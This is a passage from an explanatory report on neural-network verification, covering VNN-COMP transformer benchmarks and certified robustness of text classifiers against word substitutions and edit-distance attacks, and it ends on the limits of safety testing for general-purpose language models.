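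The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are much smaller than deployed models. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, with three attention heads (separate copies of the attention step) per layer. They divide a CIFAR-10 image into only 4 or 16 large patches. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer from 2020, has about 86 million parameters, 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 196 patches. It computes about 5.5 million attention scores per image, compared with about 2,300 for the benchmark model with 16 patches. Each score is a product that the verifier has to bound, and any looseness in the bounds carries over to the next layer.

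The benchmark includes other concessions. Its networks use batch normalization, which is a fixed linear step after training, instead of layer normalization, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input. The radius is only 1/255, and the networks correctly classify only about 60% of unchanged images.

Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 cases unresolved in 2026. A newcomer, ACT from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 robust and won the benchmark. That result needs checking, because no other verifier proved more than 123 cases and ACT received ten penalties for incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The benchmark's creators also warn that, because they filtered out images with known counterexamples, the remaining cases may not expose a verifier that wrongly reports robustness.

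### Language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. There are therefore finitely many possible inputs of a given length, but far too many to search exhaustively. With a list of 100,000 tokens, 20 free positions allow 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences.

Free-text output is also a problem because it has no margin to check. An evaluator first has to define an unacceptable answer precisely enough for a program to recognise it, so certified methods for text mostly deal with classification or tasks that have a single right answer.

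#### Word substitutions

One common region contains every version of a text in which a limited number of words are replaced by listed synonyms. If each word in a 50-word text has eight synonyms, there are 78,400 ways to replace exactly two words, and an evaluator can run a small classifier on all the resulting texts. Replacing five words gives about 7 × 10¹⁰ versions, which would take more than two years to check at 1,000 per second.

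*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) covers a region too large to search exhaustively by bounding how much word substitutions can change the network's output. The bound adds a linear term, based on the gradient at the original text, to a quadratic term, based on a cap on how fast the gradient can change. In one dimension, suppose the slope at the original text is 0.5, the slope changes by at most 2 per unit, and a synonym moves the word's embedding by 0.3. The output then changes by at most 0.5 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 0.24, so a margin of 0.4 stays positive. Training that keeps both terms small raised certified accuracy by up to 23.4% over earlier methods.

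*CluCERT* (2025) uses randomized smoothing on a much larger model, ChatGPT-3.5. It creates 1,000 variants of each input by substituting words, then derives a number of substitutions that cannot change the smoothed answer. Its experiments include sentiment, news topics and school mathematics problems. As with images, the guarantee applies to the smoothed system, not to a single run of the model.

#### Insertions and other edits

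Other certificates use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) applies this measure to text classifiers, and *AdaptDel* (2025) obtains certificates by deleting parts of the input at random and combining the classifier's predictions on the shortened inputs.

Suppose the smoothed classifier deletes each token with probability 0.9 and gives the correct label to 98% of the shortened texts. If an attacker inserts r tokens, random deletion removes all of them with probability 0.9ʳ, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as before the attack. The correct label's share of the vote is therefore at least 0.98 × 0.9ʳ. For six insertions this bound is 0.52, so the correct label keeps its majority whichever tokens the attacker inserts and wherever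 they go. For seven the bound is 0.47, which is too low to guarantee a majority.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also gives bounds for substitutions alone, deletions alone and mixtures of edits, but the classifier has to work on texts with most of their tokens missing. That may be possible when identifying the topic of a long article, but it is hard to imagine for a mathematics problem, where a single missing number can change the answer.

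A small edit can also change what a text means. Inserting "not" into "the film was good" adds only one word, but a classifier that kept its label would be wrong. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that edit distance is only a syntactic substitute for similarity of meaning. Restricting edits to listed synonyms avoids some of these errors, but it excludes most paraphrases and may allow words that don't fit the context.

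#### What a clean safety test means

Safety testers usually want to know whether any input makes a general-purpose language model behave in a seriously harmful way. None of these certificates covers that question, so testers rely on heuristic search by people, programs or other models. If they find nothing, they have shown only that this search, with this amount of effort, found nothing on this version of the model.

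Testers who draw prompts at random from a stated distribution can also report the clean-sample bound described earlier, but that bound doesn't limit how often a user who deliberately looks for failures would find them. A careful report therefore describes the search and its budget and doesn't call the model "verified".

### How far verification might scale

Recent results suggest steady progress. In their report on the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the benchmarks had grown significantly in diversity, complexity and scale, and that the best verifiers were converging on one design, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. This design benefits directly from faster hardware and better bounds. In 2026, four verifiers each proved at least 15 of the 18 VGG16 cases. On attention models, Vertex-Softmax matched or beat α-CROWN and branch and bound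 with a fraction of the computation. NeuralSAT's developers have also begun working on bounds for large GPT models.

According to the 2026 study of certified training, progress at larger perturbation radii has been only marginal since interval-based training began, and well-tuned early methods still compete with the newest ones. Many verification problems still take too much computation to solve, and because verification is NP-complete, the worst cases may never become tractable.

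Even with a faster verifier, someone must still choose the region of inputs to check. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* defines its regions in embedding space and acknowledges that this may limit the practical meaning of its results for language. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, engineers can write down the region and the required behaviour in a few lines. Nobody has a comparable description of all the texts that a general-purpose model should handle safely, or of all the acceptable answers to them.

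Verification therefore seems likely to spread first to components whose inputs and required behavior engineers can specify exactly, such as controllers, sensor networks and filters. For general-purpose models, the lack of such a specification seems to be the harder obstacle, because better bounds and faster processors won't provide one.
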